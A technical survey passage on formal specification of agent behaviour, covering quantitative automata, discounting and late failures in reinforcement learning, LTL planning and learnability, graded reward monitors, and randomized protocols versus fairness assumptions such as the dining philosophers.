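Algorithms need a finite description of the property. A quantitative automaton has finitely many states and reads a run one observation at a time. Each transition has a rational number as its weight, and a value function turns the infinite sequence of weights into a single value:

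- *Inf* and *Sup* take the lowest and the highest weight.
- *LimInf* and *LimSup* take the lowest and the highest weight that occurs infinitely often.
- *LimInfAvg* and *LimSupAvg* take the long-run average, using the lower or upper limit if the running average never settles.
- *DSum* takes the discounted sum v₀ + λv₁ + λ²v₂ + …, where the discount factor λ is between 0 and 1.

If the automaton is nondeterministic, it may have several ways to read the same run, and the best one counts.

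Inf and DSum automata are always safe. For limits and long-run averages, an algorithm can construct the closure in polynomial time. It computes the highest value achievable from each state, makes this value the weight of every transition into the state, and changes the value function to Inf. The new weights never rise along a run, because a state's successors can't achieve a higher value than the state itself. For Sup, the automaton's states must first record the highest weight seen so far.

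We can test whether an automaton is safe by comparing it with its closure. The table gives the complexity of this and other problems for nondeterministic automata. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory but probably need more than polynomial time, and EXPSPACE problems can be solved with an exponential amount of memory.

| Question | Inf | Sup, LimInf, LimSup | Long-run averages | Discounted sum |
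|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does some run have value at least v? | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Does every run have value at least v? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | undecidable | open |
| Is the property safe? | always | PSPACE-complete | in EXPSPACE, PSPACE-hard | always |
| Is the property live? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

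For deterministic automata, all of these questions take only polynomial time.

Safety is decidable for nondeterministic automata that compute long-run averages, which is surprising because no algorithm can decide whether two such automata always agree. An automaton therefore can't, in general, be compared directly with its closure. Boker and colleagues instead make the closure deterministic, which can take exponentially many states, and subtract its weights from those of the original automaton. The closure's weights become constant after some point on every run, so subtracting the weights also subtracts the averages. The original is safe exactly when the difference is 0 on every run, and an algorithm can decide whether an automaton has the same value on every run. The liveness test also checks for a constant value, since these automata are live exactly when their closure is always ⊤.

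*QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first general software tool for quantitative automata. The tool covers all the value functions above except discounted sums. Besides answering the questions in the table, it can compare two automata, construct decompositions and monitor a running system by tracking the highest and lowest values still possible. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) added runs as evidence for the tool's answers. In the paper's example, the value is a device's long-run average power use. QuAK finds that this property isn't safe and returns the run on which the device always stays in low-power mode. The average on that run is 2, but after every prefix an average of 4 is still possible.

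Ordinary quantitative automata can't express the average response time because their finitely many weights limit how high a value can be, while a grant may come arbitrarily late. *Extending QuAK with Nested Quantitative Automata* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a parent automaton that starts a child automaton at each request. The child counts the steps until the next grant, and the parent averages the counts. If requests arrive at steps 1 and 4 and a grant follows at step 6, the children return 5 and 2, for an average of 3.5.

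The extended tool translates a question about a nested automaton and a threshold into an equivalent question about an ordinary automaton. It can decide whether some run has an average response time of at least v when the average is defined by the upper limit. Nobody knows whether an algorithm exists for the lower limit. Whether every run reaches an average of v is undecidable for nested automata in general.

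A nested automaton accepts a run only if every child automaton eventually stops. It therefore rejects any run on which the server never answers some request, so a search for slow runs will miss these runs. Engineers need a separate check that every request gets an answer.

### From runs to random policies

The definitions above concern single runs, but one can extend them to random behavior with a standard convergence theorem. Under a fixed policy, the runs come from a Markov chain. A safe property Φ with values between 0 and 1 then has an expected value, because for each v the runs with value at least v form an ordinary safety property, which always has a probability.

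Let Bₙ be the best value still possible after n steps. On every run w, Bₙ never rises, and it tends to Φ(w) because a safe property equals its closure. Since the values are bounded, E[Bₙ] also falls to E[Φ] as n grows.

For the running example, let Φ be 1 if the agent never crashes and 0 if it does. Then Bₙ is 1 until a crash and 0 afterward, and E[Bₙ] is the probability of no crash so far, which falls from 1 toward 0.9.

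So "the expected value is at least c" is a safety requirement in the sense Katoen and colleagues defined for probabilistic trees. If the claim is false, E[Bₙ] drops below c for some n, and no behavior after step n can make it true. By the same argument, "the expected value is at most c" is a safety requirement if Φ is bounded and co-safe.

The argument works only if the values are bounded. Suppose a server receives a request and grants it with probability 1/2 at each tick. The minimum response time is safe, and its expected value is at most 2 ticks. But until the first grant, the best value still possible, Bₙ, is infinite. The request is still waiting after n ticks with probability 2^(−n), which is never zero, so E[Bₙ] is infinite for every n. Capping the response time at 100 ticks removes the problem.

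Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Language Automata*, studied how hard it is to compute expected values. They use one automaton to give each run a value, then combine the values of all the runs a system can produce, for instance by taking the worst or the expected value. For a finite Markov chain and a deterministic automaton, computing the expected value takes polynomial time for all the value functions above. If the automaton is nondeterministic and takes the best reading of each run, the problem is PSPACE-complete for Inf, Sup, LimInf and LimSup, undecidable for long-run averages, and open for discounted sums.

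### A good average can hide bad runs

A bound on the expected value differs from a bound on the probability of a low value. Suppose one agent always achieves a value of 0.9, while another achieves 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. If the expected value must be at least 0.92, only the second agent meets the requirement, since its expected value is 0.95. But it would violate a requirement that the value fall below 0.5 with probability at most 0.01, which the first agent meets.

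If the values are between 0 and 1, Markov's inequality uses the expected value to bound the probability of a low value. When the expected value is at least 1 − ε, the probability of a value of v or less is at most ε/(1 − v). For example, an expected value of 0.999 limits the probability of a value of 0.5 or less to 0.2 percent, while an expected value of 0.95 limits it only to 10 percent.

A bound on the probability of low values does not limit how low those values can be. If costs have no upper limit, an agent may exceed a cost of 100 with probability only 0.001 and still have an infinite expected cost.

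Given a model of the agent, finitely many prefixes can refute either requirement for a safe property. A counterexample to a bound on the probability of a value below v is like a list of crashing paths, except that each prefix rules out a value of at least v instead of ending in a crash.

### Discounting and late failures

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents with rewards, usually maximizes an expected discounted sum. If each step brings a reward between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total is at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. After n steps, the remaining rewards can add between 0 and 100 × 0.99^n, so the possible totals lie in an interval of that width. The interval shrinks to the actual total as n grows, so finitely many steps are enough to refute any false claim that the total is at least v or at most v. Discounted sums are therefore both safe and co-safe.

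Boker and colleagues call a property discounting if, for every ε > 0, there is a number n such that after any n steps all the values still possible are within ε of each other. They prove more generally that, for values on a single scale with a measure of distance, the discounting properties are exactly those that are both safe and co-safe. Sarac (2025), in *A monitoring-oriented theory and classification of quantitative specifications*, shows that a monitor with finitely many states can approximate such properties to any desired precision, for example by following the first n steps and ignoring the rest.

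Discounting makes sums easy to monitor and easier to learn from short runs, but it also makes them insensitive to the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after the first 459 steps contributes less than 1 percent of the maximum total. A failure at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004, so its penalty would have to be about 23,000 times as large as an immediate one to count the same.

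An agent that is certain to fail can even score higher on discounted reward than one that almost never fails. Suppose agents earn 1 per step until they fail and nothing afterward. An agent that always fails after 1,000 steps has a discounted total of 99.996. An agent that fails at the very start with probability 0.0001, and otherwise never fails, has an expected discounted total of 99.99.

A constant hazard is almost as hard to detect from the expected discounted total. An agent with a hazard of 0.0001 per step almost surely fails eventually, but its expected discounted total is still about 99.0 out of 100.

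A discount factor closer to 1 only postpones the problem. At 0.9999, a failure at step 1,000 keeps about 90 percent of its weight, but one at step 100,000 keeps only about 0.005 percent. Long-run averages give no weight to any finite stretch of a run. A permanent breakdown lowers the average however late it comes, but an agent that deletes irreplaceable data once and then works normally has a perfect average.

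An Inf property, such as the lowest safety score at any step, gives a failure the same weight whenever it happens. Designers who care about late failures can therefore keep the discounted reward to measure performance and separately bound the probability that the lowest score falls below a threshold during the agent's working life.

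## Which temporal formulas can be planned for and learned from finite runs?

For a finite MDP, standard algorithms can find a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching a set of goal states. A formula such as "fetch the parcel, then deliver it, and stay off the stairs until then" describes a whole run, so it doesn't directly give a set of goal states. A planner can turn it into a reachability problem if a finite prefix always reveals when a run satisfies the formula, or always reveals when a run violates it.

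### Safe and co-safe by form

The opposite of a bad prefix is a *good prefix*, a finite beginning of a run whose every continuation satisfies the formula. Every run that satisfies a co-safe formula has one. For "¬crashed U finished", the prefix becomes good as soon as the agent finishes without having crashed.

The operators in a formula often reveal its type. One first moves every negation inward until it applies only to an atom such as *crashed*, for example by rewriting "not always a" as "eventually not a". The formula is then

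- *syntactically co-safe* if its only temporal operators are "next", "eventually" and "until";
- *syntactically safe* if its only temporal operators are "next", "always", "weak until" and "release".

The formula a R b, read "a releases b", means that b holds up to and including the first moment when a holds, or forever if a never does. Negation turns "until" into "release", since ¬(a U b) is equivalent to ¬a R ¬b. The negation of a syntactically safe formula is therefore syntactically co-safe, and vice versa.

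If a run satisfies a syntactically co-safe formula, every "until" and "eventually" that the formula relies on is fulfilled after finitely many steps, and each "next" adds only one more, so some finite prefix guarantees satisfaction whatever happens later. A run that violates a syntactically safe formula satisfies the formula's negation, which is co-safe, so a finite prefix also suffices to establish the violation.

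### Safe formulas that don't look safe

The formula (a U b) ∨ G a contains an "until", so it isn't syntactically safe. But it means the same as "a weak until b", which is a safety property. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, give a less obvious example:

[G(q ∨ FG p) ∧ G(r ∨ FG ¬p)] ∨ G q ∨ G r.

Suppose q and r each fail at some point. The part in brackets would then require p to eventually stay true forever and also to eventually stay false forever, which is impossible. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to "always q, or always r". A prefix in which both q and r have failed is bad, but seeing why requires noticing the contradiction.

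Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix *informative* if it contains everything needed to explain the violation without this extra reasoning. They call a safety formula *pathologically safe* if some violating run has no informative prefix, as in the example above. Syntactically safe formulas are never pathologically safe, but their informative prefixes may be longer than their shortest bad prefixes. For example, "always p, unless q is both true and false at the next step" means "always p", because the exception is impossible. A single state without p is already a bad prefix, but an informative prefix needs one more state to rule out the exception.

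An algorithm can test whether a given LTL formula is safe. It builds an automaton for the formula, deletes the states from which the automaton can't accept any run, and makes all the remaining states accepting. The new automaton accepts exactly the runs in the formula's safety closure, so the formula is safe if and only if all of those runs satisfy it. Sistla showed in 1994 that this problem is PSPACE-complete. Recognizing safety is feasible for many LTL formulas, but no algorithm can do it for all PCTL formulas.

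### Planning as reachability

To plan for a co-safe formula, software follows these steps:

1. It translates the formula into a deterministic automaton that reads finite sequences of observations and accepts exactly the good prefixes.
2. It combines the MDP with the automaton. Each state of this *product* is a pair, consisting of a state of the MDP and a state of the automaton. The agent's action moves the MDP, and the labels of the new state move the automaton.
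3. It finds a policy for the product that maximizes the probability of reaching an accepting automaton state.
4. It runs this policy on the real agent, using the automaton as memory.

Suppose a delivery robot starts in a hall. It returns there safely from the depot and the office, but it can't leave the stairs once it has fallen down them. In the hall it has three actions:

| Action | Depot | Office | Still in the hall | Stairs |
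|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the depot | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Take the ramp | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Take the elevator | 0 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The robot must visit the depot and then the office, without touching the stairs on the way:

¬stairs U (depot ∧ (¬stairs U office)).

The automaton has four states: *empty*, *carrying*, *delivered* and *failed*. It moves from *empty* to *carrying* when the robot reaches the depot, and from *carrying* to *delivered* when the robot reaches the office. If the robot reaches the stairs before delivery, the automaton moves to *failed*. With four locations, the product has 16 location-state pairs, but the robot can reach only six of them by the time the automaton enters *delivered* or *failed*.

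Let x be the best probability of success from the hall once the robot has the parcel. The ramp gives 0.90. Repeatedly trying the elevator gives x = 0.38 + 0.60x, so x = 0.95. The robot should therefore go to the depot first and then keep trying the elevator. This plan succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931.

The best action in the hall depends on whether the robot has the parcel. A policy that always chose the same action there would never complete the task, because it would never visit both the depot and the office.

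Adding a deadline can change the plan. If the robot has time for only one attempt to reach the office, the ramp is better. With two attempts, it should try the elevator first and the ramp second. This plan succeeds with probability 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.92. Formulas with a deadline are also co-safe, but their automata must count steps.

The same approach applies to learned policies. In Gross's experiments, a taxi must complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on too little fuel. This requirement is a co-safe formula if the fuel condition no longer applies after the second job.

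### How large can the automaton get?

In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Kupferman and Vardi's proof uses a task like this one. A robot reads a stream of n-digit binary codes and, after a signal, must see a code that has already appeared. A formula of length proportional to n² can express this. But when the signal comes, a deterministic automaton's state must record which of the 2^n codes have appeared, and there are 2^(2^n) possible sets. For five-digit codes, that is about 4.3 billion sets.

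A nondeterministic automaton can be much smaller because it can guess which code will follow the signal. Kupferman and Vardi also show that an automaton used for verification only has to recognize one bad prefix of each violating run. For safety formulas that are not pathological, this reduces the size to a single exponential. A planner can't generally use such an automaton in the product, because the policy would have to make the guesses before chance determines what happens next.

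Typical robot tasks are far from the worst case. If a robot must visit k rooms in any order, the automaton only has to record which rooms the robot has visited, so it needs 2^k states.

### Avoiding bad prefixes

For a safe formula, the planner uses the automaton for its negation, which accepts the bad prefixes, and minimizes the probability of reaching an accepting state:

highest probability of satisfying the safe formula = 1 − lowest probability of a bad prefix.

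Replacing both "untils" in the delivery formula with "weak untils" gives a safe formula, which requires only that the robot not touch the stairs before it delivers the parcel. The lowest probability of a bad prefix is 0.069, so the highest probability of satisfying the formula is again 0.931. The two formulas have the same maximum because every action in the hall risks putting the robot on the stairs, so a robot that never delivers the parcel almost surely ends up there.

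If the robot could also wait in the hall without risk, it could satisfy the safe formula with probability 1 by waiting forever, but the best probability for the co-safe formula would still be 0.931.

### Robots with changing tasks

*Optimal and Dynamic Planning for Markov Decision Processes with Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2014) applied this method to a mobile robot in a university building. The map had 20 locations, and some moves could fail. For example, a move from location 13 to location 11 succeeded with probability 0.85 and otherwise ended at location 12 or 14. The planner minimized the expected distance the robot had to travel to complete its tasks.

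Three tasks arrived one after another while the robot was moving: visit locations 3 and 18 in either order, visit 9 and then 14, and reach 0 without passing through 8. Each time, the planner started from the current state of the product, which recorded how much of each task the robot had already done. The product never had more than 110 states, compared with 394 if the robot had received all three tasks at the start. When an obstacle diverted the robot, it didn't need a new plan, because the policy already specified an action for its new location.

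That method assumed that the robot could complete its tasks with probability one, but in an office building a locked door may prevent this. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) therefore ranks three objectives. The planner first maximizes the probability of completing the whole task, then maximizes the progress made if completion is impossible, and finally minimizes the expected time.

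In one simulated example, the robot had to visit three rooms, each with a 0.9 chance of an open door, and avoid a spot in front of a fire exit. The direct route had a 0.2 chance of taking it to the forbidden spot, so the robot took a detour. It completed the task with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. If the planner had considered only this probability, the robot would have had no instructions after finding a locked door, because every action would then have had zero probability of success. Because the planner also used the other two objectives, the robot went on to the remaining rooms. Real robots used the approach for periods of up to four months.

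### What a learner can't guarantee

These planners need to know the transition probabilities, but a reinforcement learning agent has to learn from experience. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that learning this way rules out a standard kind of guarantee for most formulas.

The guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of sampled transitions it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense, in every finite MDP, exactly when it is *finitary*, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run settle whether it satisfies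 the formula. The finitary formulas are those that are both safe and co-safe.

"Eventually h" is co-safe but not finitary. Every successful run has a good prefix, but that prefix can be arbitrarily long. An example with two environments shows why this prevents a guarantee. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal h with probability p, and action 2 leads to a trap q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The second environment is the same with the two actions swapped.

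In either environment, always choosing the correct action reaches the goal with probability 1, and always choosing the wrong one leads to the trap with probability 1. A policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so if ε is less than 1/2, no policy is within ε of optimal in both.

If the agent never leaves g during training, it has no evidence about which environment it is in. This happens with probability at least (1 − p)^N after N samples, and the learner then does no better than a coin toss in at least one of the environments. To keep the probability of a bad policy at or below δ, it needs

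N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is about 230 samples if p = 0.01, 2,300 if p = 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p may be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment. This is true even if the learner has a simulator that lets it try any action in any state.

A deadline removes the difficulty. Suppose the agent must reach h within 100 steps and p is one in a million. The right action then succeeds with probability about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one lowers the probability of success by at most that much. Without a deadline, the same rare transition determines the outcome of nearly every run.

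The safety formula "never q" fails in the same two environments, because avoiding the trap forever also requires choosing the right action. For any other formula that isn't finitary, Yang and colleagues find a run that repeats a loop forever, where leaving the loop at any time could reverse the verdict, and build a similar pair of environments around that loop.

They also tested existing learning algorithms on "eventually h". As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply. The theorem is about the worst case, so an algorithm may still learn quickly in a particular environment. But its users can't tell from the number of samples alone whether it has learned enough.

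### Assumptions that restore guarantees

The most direct remedy is a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. A 2014 method by Brázdil and colleagues uses such a bound to give a PAC guarantee. If the bound is 0.01, an action that can leave a state has less than a 5 percent chance of never doing so in 299 tries. A long series of tries without a transition is therefore evidence that the transition is impossible. The guarantee depends on the bound being correct, and a guessed bound is most likely to exclude the rare events that matter most for safety.

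Another option is to tell the learner which transitions are possible. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) notes that a method by Fu and Topcu requires this knowledge. It would immediately identify the right action in the example above, but it isn't always enough. Suppose that either action can lead to both h and q, with probabilities 0.9p and 0.1p for one action and the reverse for the other. Both environments then have the same possible transitions, and the learner again needs more samples as p shrinks. Fu and Topcu's guarantee also depends on how long the MDP takes to approach its long-run behavior, so a fixed number of samples is enough only if that time is bounded.

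Designers can also ask for less:

- They can add a deadline, which makes an "eventually" or "until" formula finitary. Written in plain LTL, "a holds for 100 steps" needs 100 separate terms, so researchers have developed more compact languages for such tasks.
- They can accept whatever accuracy the learner achieves in the time available. A method by Ashok and colleagues returns a policy together with its ε, which may be as high as 1 and then guarantees nothing.
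- They can replace the formula with a discounted version. Yang and colleagues conjecture that such versions are PAC-learnable at any fixed discount.

### Learning in a single endless run

Reinforcement learning usually divides training into episodes and returns the agent to its starting state after each one. But an agent that controls a factory may have only one continuous run. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) studies which formulas an agent can learn from such a run.

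An *absolute liveness* property contains at least one run, and adding any finite beginning to a run in the property gives another run in the property. An LTL formula φ expresses such a property exactly when φ is satisfiable and equivalent to "eventually φ". "Eventually a" and "infinitely often a" are examples. "a now, or eventually b" is live but not absolutely live. A run that begins with a and never contains b satisfies this formula, but adding a state with neither label to the front gives a run that does not.

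Early mistakes affect neither an absolute liveness property nor a long-run average reward. Kazemi and colleagues therefore combine the MDP with an automaton for the formula and give a reward of 1 for each accepting transition. Their learning algorithm, Differential Q-learning, estimates the average reward and the relative value of each action. It requires a *communicating* MDP, in which some policy leads from any state to any other, so the whole MDP is a single end component.

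Even if the MDP is communicating, the product may not be. For example, the automaton for "eventually always a, or eventually always not a" can commit to one option and then be unable to switch. Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action that returns the automaton, but not the agent, to its initial state. This is harmless if the agent resets only finitely often, because no finite beginning of a run affects whether the run satisfies the formula.

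Each reset carries a penalty, so that a policy that resets forever has a lower average reward than one that eventually stops. For example, if every policy that keeps resetting does so in at least 1 percent of steps, a penalty of 100 per reset makes its average reward at most −100 × 0.01 + 0.99 = −0.01, while a policy that eventually stops resetting has an average of at least 0.

With a suitable penalty, the algorithm converges to a policy that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability. On several benchmarks, it reliably found optimal policies in the continuing setting, including cases where earlier methods failed. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, because convergence doesn't guarantee how good the policy is after a given number of steps. The size of the penalty also depends on transition probabilities the learner doesn't know.

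The assumption of a communicating MDP excludes irreversible failures, such as a robot getting stuck on the stairs forever. The restriction to absolute liveness also excludes requirements such as "never crash" and "don't crash before finishing", because adding a crash to the start of an acceptable run would violate them. The method therefore suits recurring tasks in which the agent can undo every mistake, and designers must enforce safety in some other way.

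### Rewards from graded formulas

An automaton that rewards a learner only for completing a task gives it little guidance along the way. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) instead use formulas whose values range from 0 to 1. They interpret the formulas on finite runs, as Dantas and colleagues do for the plans of LLM agents.

A reward monitor reads the states as they arrive and gives a reward at each step based on the formula's current value. The value of "a and b" is the lower of the two values, and the value of "not a" is 1 minus the value of a. "Eventually a" takes the highest value of a so far, and "always a" takes the lowest. The monitor stores these running values in registers, and its size grows linearly with the size of the formula.

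In one task, an agent must balance a pole on a cart. The atom *balanced* has the value (0.209 − |angle|)/0.209, with the angle in radians, or 0 if the pole leans further than 0.209. At an angle of 0.05, the value is 0.76. If the pole later leans to 0.10, the value of "always balanced" falls to 0.52 and stays there even if the pole recovers.

Adalat and Belardinelli treat violations of syntactically safe formulas separately. After a violation, the monitor gives a reward of zero or a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode and blocks the rewards from all other formulas. This matches the idea that nothing can repair a bad prefix. But if the episode continues, the agent has no incentive to avoid a second violation, because all its actions now receive the same reward.

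They compared graded monitors with true-or-false monitors and hand-written rewards in 12 simulated environments. For six of these environments, the table gives the average percentage of the task completed, measured over the whole of training.

| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
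| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The graded monitors did better than the true-or-false monitors in all 12 environments except Frozen Lake. The difference was largest in physical control tasks such as Acrobot, where an angle or a distance measures progress well. In grid worlds, the straight-line distance to a goal can mislead an agent because it ignores walls. Hand-written rewards still did best in 9 of the 12, partly because some used information that the agent couldn't observe.

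A higher graded reward doesn't necessarily mean a higher probability of satisfying the formula, because a policy can earn a high average reward and still drop the pole in some episodes. An engineer who needs a bound on the probability of dropping the pole must check the trained policy against the original true-or-false formula.

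## When can randomness replace a fairness assumption?

A model of concurrent processes usually leaves open which process moves next. On some runs, one process never gets a turn, and these runs make most "eventually" claims false. *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, by van Glabbeek and Höfner, gives an example of a program with two threads. One sets y to 0, and the other keeps adding 1 to y while y is positive. The claim that y eventually becomes 0 is false, because on one run the second thread takes every step.

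A *fairness assumption* excludes such runs. It has two common versions:

- *Weak fairness*: if a step stays available forever from some point on, it happens infinitely often.
- *Strong fairness*: if a step is available infinitely often, it happens infinitely often.

Weak fairness is enough for the two threads, because the step that sets y to 0 stays available until it happens, but it is not enough for two processes that compete for a lock. If one process takes and releases the lock forever, the lock is repeatedly available to the other process but never stays available, so weak fairness allows a run in which the other process never takes it. Strong fairness excludes this run. Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi, in *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness*, introduced several versions of fairness for proving that concurrent programs terminate.

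Fairness restricts only infinite behavior, whereas a safety violation occurs in a finite prefix and cannot be undone by how the run continues. Safety verification can therefore ignore fairness, as Katoen and colleagues note. A liveness proof that assumes fairness guarantees the property only when the implementation is fair, and van Glabbeek and Höfner warn that ordinary implementations tend not to be.

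### A chance that keeps coming back

Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two threads moves next. The run that ignores the first thread is still possible, but it has probability zero, like an endless sequence of tails. So y becomes 0 almost surely, without a fairness assumption.

The same holds for any finite Markov chain if the goal is reachable from every state the process can enter before reaching it. The argument is the same as for an agent that almost surely fails because every state has a path to failure. For some number of steps k and some positive c, the process reaches the goal within k steps with probability at least c from any such state. The probability that it misses the goal for mk steps is therefore at most (1 − c)^m, which tends to 0 as m grows. The condition is also necessary, because if the process can enter a state from which the goal is unreachable before reaching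 the goal, then with positive probability it does so and never reaches the goal.

The exact probabilities affect c but not the conclusion. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads three times in a row. With a fair coin, the next three tosses are all heads with probability 1/8, so c is 1/8 and 105 tosses are enough for a 99 percent chance of success. If the coin lands heads only 1 percent of the time, c is one in a million. Success is still almost sure, but the bound now gives about 14 million tosses for the same 99 percent chance.

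In *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs* (1982), Hart, Sharir and Pnueli proved a result of this kind for concurrent processes, using only information about which transitions are possible. McIver and Morgan credit Moshe Vardi with extending the principle to all LTL properties that must hold with probability one. In a finite model, an engineer can therefore verify such a property without measuring any probabilities, if they know which ones are zero.

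### The dining philosophers

Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem is the standard example of randomness replacing a rule. Several philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbors. A hungry philosopher needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat and can pick up only one at a time. If everyone picks up the left chopstick and waits for the right one, nobody ever eats.

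Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no deterministic protocol can prevent this kind of deadlock if all philosophers follow the same rules, start in the same state and communicate only through the chopsticks they share. Suppose the philosophers take turns around the table, one action each. Because they start in the same state, they all do the same thing in each round and end it in the same state. If one philosopher ended a round with two chopsticks, everyone would have two, but there are only as many chopsticks as philosophers, so nobody ever eats.

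Their solution adds a coin toss. A hungry philosopher follows these steps:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose the left or the right chopstick.
2. Wait until that chopstick is free, then pick it up.
3. If the other chopstick is free, pick it up and eat. Otherwise, put the first one down and go back to step 1.

Lehmann and Rabin let a hostile scheduler choose the order of turns. Its choices can depend on everything that has happened, including past coin tosses, but not on future tosses. It only has to give every philosopher infinitely many turns.

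To see why somebody eats, suppose that Plato sits directly to the left of Aristotle, and that Plato last tossed "left" and Aristotle "right". Each now tries to pick up his outer chopstick first and the one they share second. Neither will hold the shared chopstick while waiting for another, so the first to reach for it can usually eat. Lehmann and Rabin prove that, if both keep trying, one of them eats within two further tosses with probability at least 1/2. The bound of 1/2 allows for cases where one of them has already found the shared chopstick taken and must toss again.

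In a deadlock, every philosopher would almost surely keep tossing forever, and this favorable arrangement would almost surely recur between some pair of neighbors. Each recurrence gives a new chance of at least 1/2 of ending the deadlock, so deadlock has probability zero. Lehmann and Rabin called such proofs "extremely slippery" and said that theirs followed several incorrect ones.

The guarantee is only that *somebody* eats. A hostile scheduler can still, with probability one, starve all philosophers except one. Lehmann and Rabin also give a "courteous" protocol, in which philosophers signal when they are hungry and each chopstick records which neighbor ate last. A philosopher who has eaten more recently than a hungry neighbor doesn't take their shared chopstick as the first of the two needed to eat. Under this protocol, every hungry philosopher almost surely eats.

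*On the generalized dining philosophers problem* (Herescu and Palamidessi, 2001) shows that both protocols can fail when the philosophers and chopsticks are not arranged in a simple ring, and proposes a different protocol that uses random priorities.

A guarantee of almost-sure success sets no deadline, but a stronger assumption about the scheduler can provide one. *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for the PRISM model checker, cites a bound by Lynch, Saias and Segala. If every philosopher who is trying to eat gets a turn within one time unit, somebody eats within 13 time units with probability at least 1/8. Repeating this argument 35 times gives at least a 99 percent chance that somebody eats within 455 time units.

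### The scheduler still needs an assumption

The philosophers' coin tosses replace a rule for breaking ties, but they don't guarantee that the scheduler gives every philosopher a turn. In an MDP for concurrent processes, the processes make the random choices, and the scheduler is the policy that decides which process moves next. If the scheduler never selects a philosopher, that philosopher never eats.

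Giving every process infinitely many turns may not be enough either. Suppose one process must pass through a gate, while another repeatedly sets the gate to open or closed, each with probability 1/2. A scheduler that can observe the gate can let the first process try only when the gate is closed. Both processes almost surely get infinitely many turns, but the first never gets through. If the scheduler instead tossed a coin to choose the next process, the first would almost surely get through.

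The difference comes from end components. A run of a finite MDP almost surely settles in one, and if the scheduler is fair, this component must include a step of every process. The processes therefore reach a goal almost surely under every fair scheduler exactly when they can't first enter an end component that avoids the goal and contains a step of every process. The gate example has such a component, which consists of both positions of the gate, all the steps that reset the gate, and the failed attempts to pass while it is closed.

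If reaching the goal is not almost sure, its lowest probability under fair schedulers is 1 minus the highest probability of reaching one of these components before the goal. *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (1983) analyzes this worst case for programs that should terminate. Vardi (1985) and Christel Baier and Marta Kwiatkowska (1998) developed methods for verifying temporal properties under fair schedulers.

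Fairness does not lower the worst-case probability of a crash. A hostile scheduler can follow the most dangerous policy for a long time and then start treating every process fairly. If it switches late enough, the crash probability is arbitrarily close to the worst case. An upper bound on the crash probability that holds under all fair schedulers therefore holds under all schedulers.

A scheduler that is fair in the usual sense may postpone a step for any finite length of time. In *Finitary Fairness*, Alur and Henzinger (1994) propose assuming instead that there is some limit k on consecutive postponements, whose value need not be known. Under this assumption, the first process almost surely gets through the gate, because whatever k is, the gate will almost surely stay open for k resets in a row at some point, and the scheduler must then let the process through.

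Sometimes a small change to the model removes the need for a fairness assumption. In Lehmann and Rabin's protocol, a scheduler can keep choosing a philosopher who is waiting for a taken chopstick, so nothing changes. *Randomized Dining Philosophers Without Fairness Assumption* (Duflot, Fribourg and Picaronny) removes these empty steps, so the scheduler can only choose a philosopher who can act, and proves that somebody then eats with probability one under any scheduler. But a malicious scheduler can make the expected number of steps grow at least exponentially with the number of philosophers, and it can still ignore a particular philosopher forever.

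Randomness also can't always replace an asymmetry between processes. Hart and colleagues proved that, in their model, no fully symmetric randomized protocol can both keep two processes from using a resource at the same time and ensure that every waiting process gets its turn. The courteous philosophers have more information, because each chopstick distinguishes its left user from its right and records which ate last.

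### Extreme fairness

Fairness assumptions can also replace randomness in a proof, which makes it possible to prove probabilistic claims without calculating probabilities. Amir Pnueli introduced *extreme fairness* for this purpose in 1983. It requires that, for any condition on states that a formula can express, if a run makes a certain random choice infinitely often in states that meet the condition, then each possible outcome of the choice also occurs infinitely often in such states.

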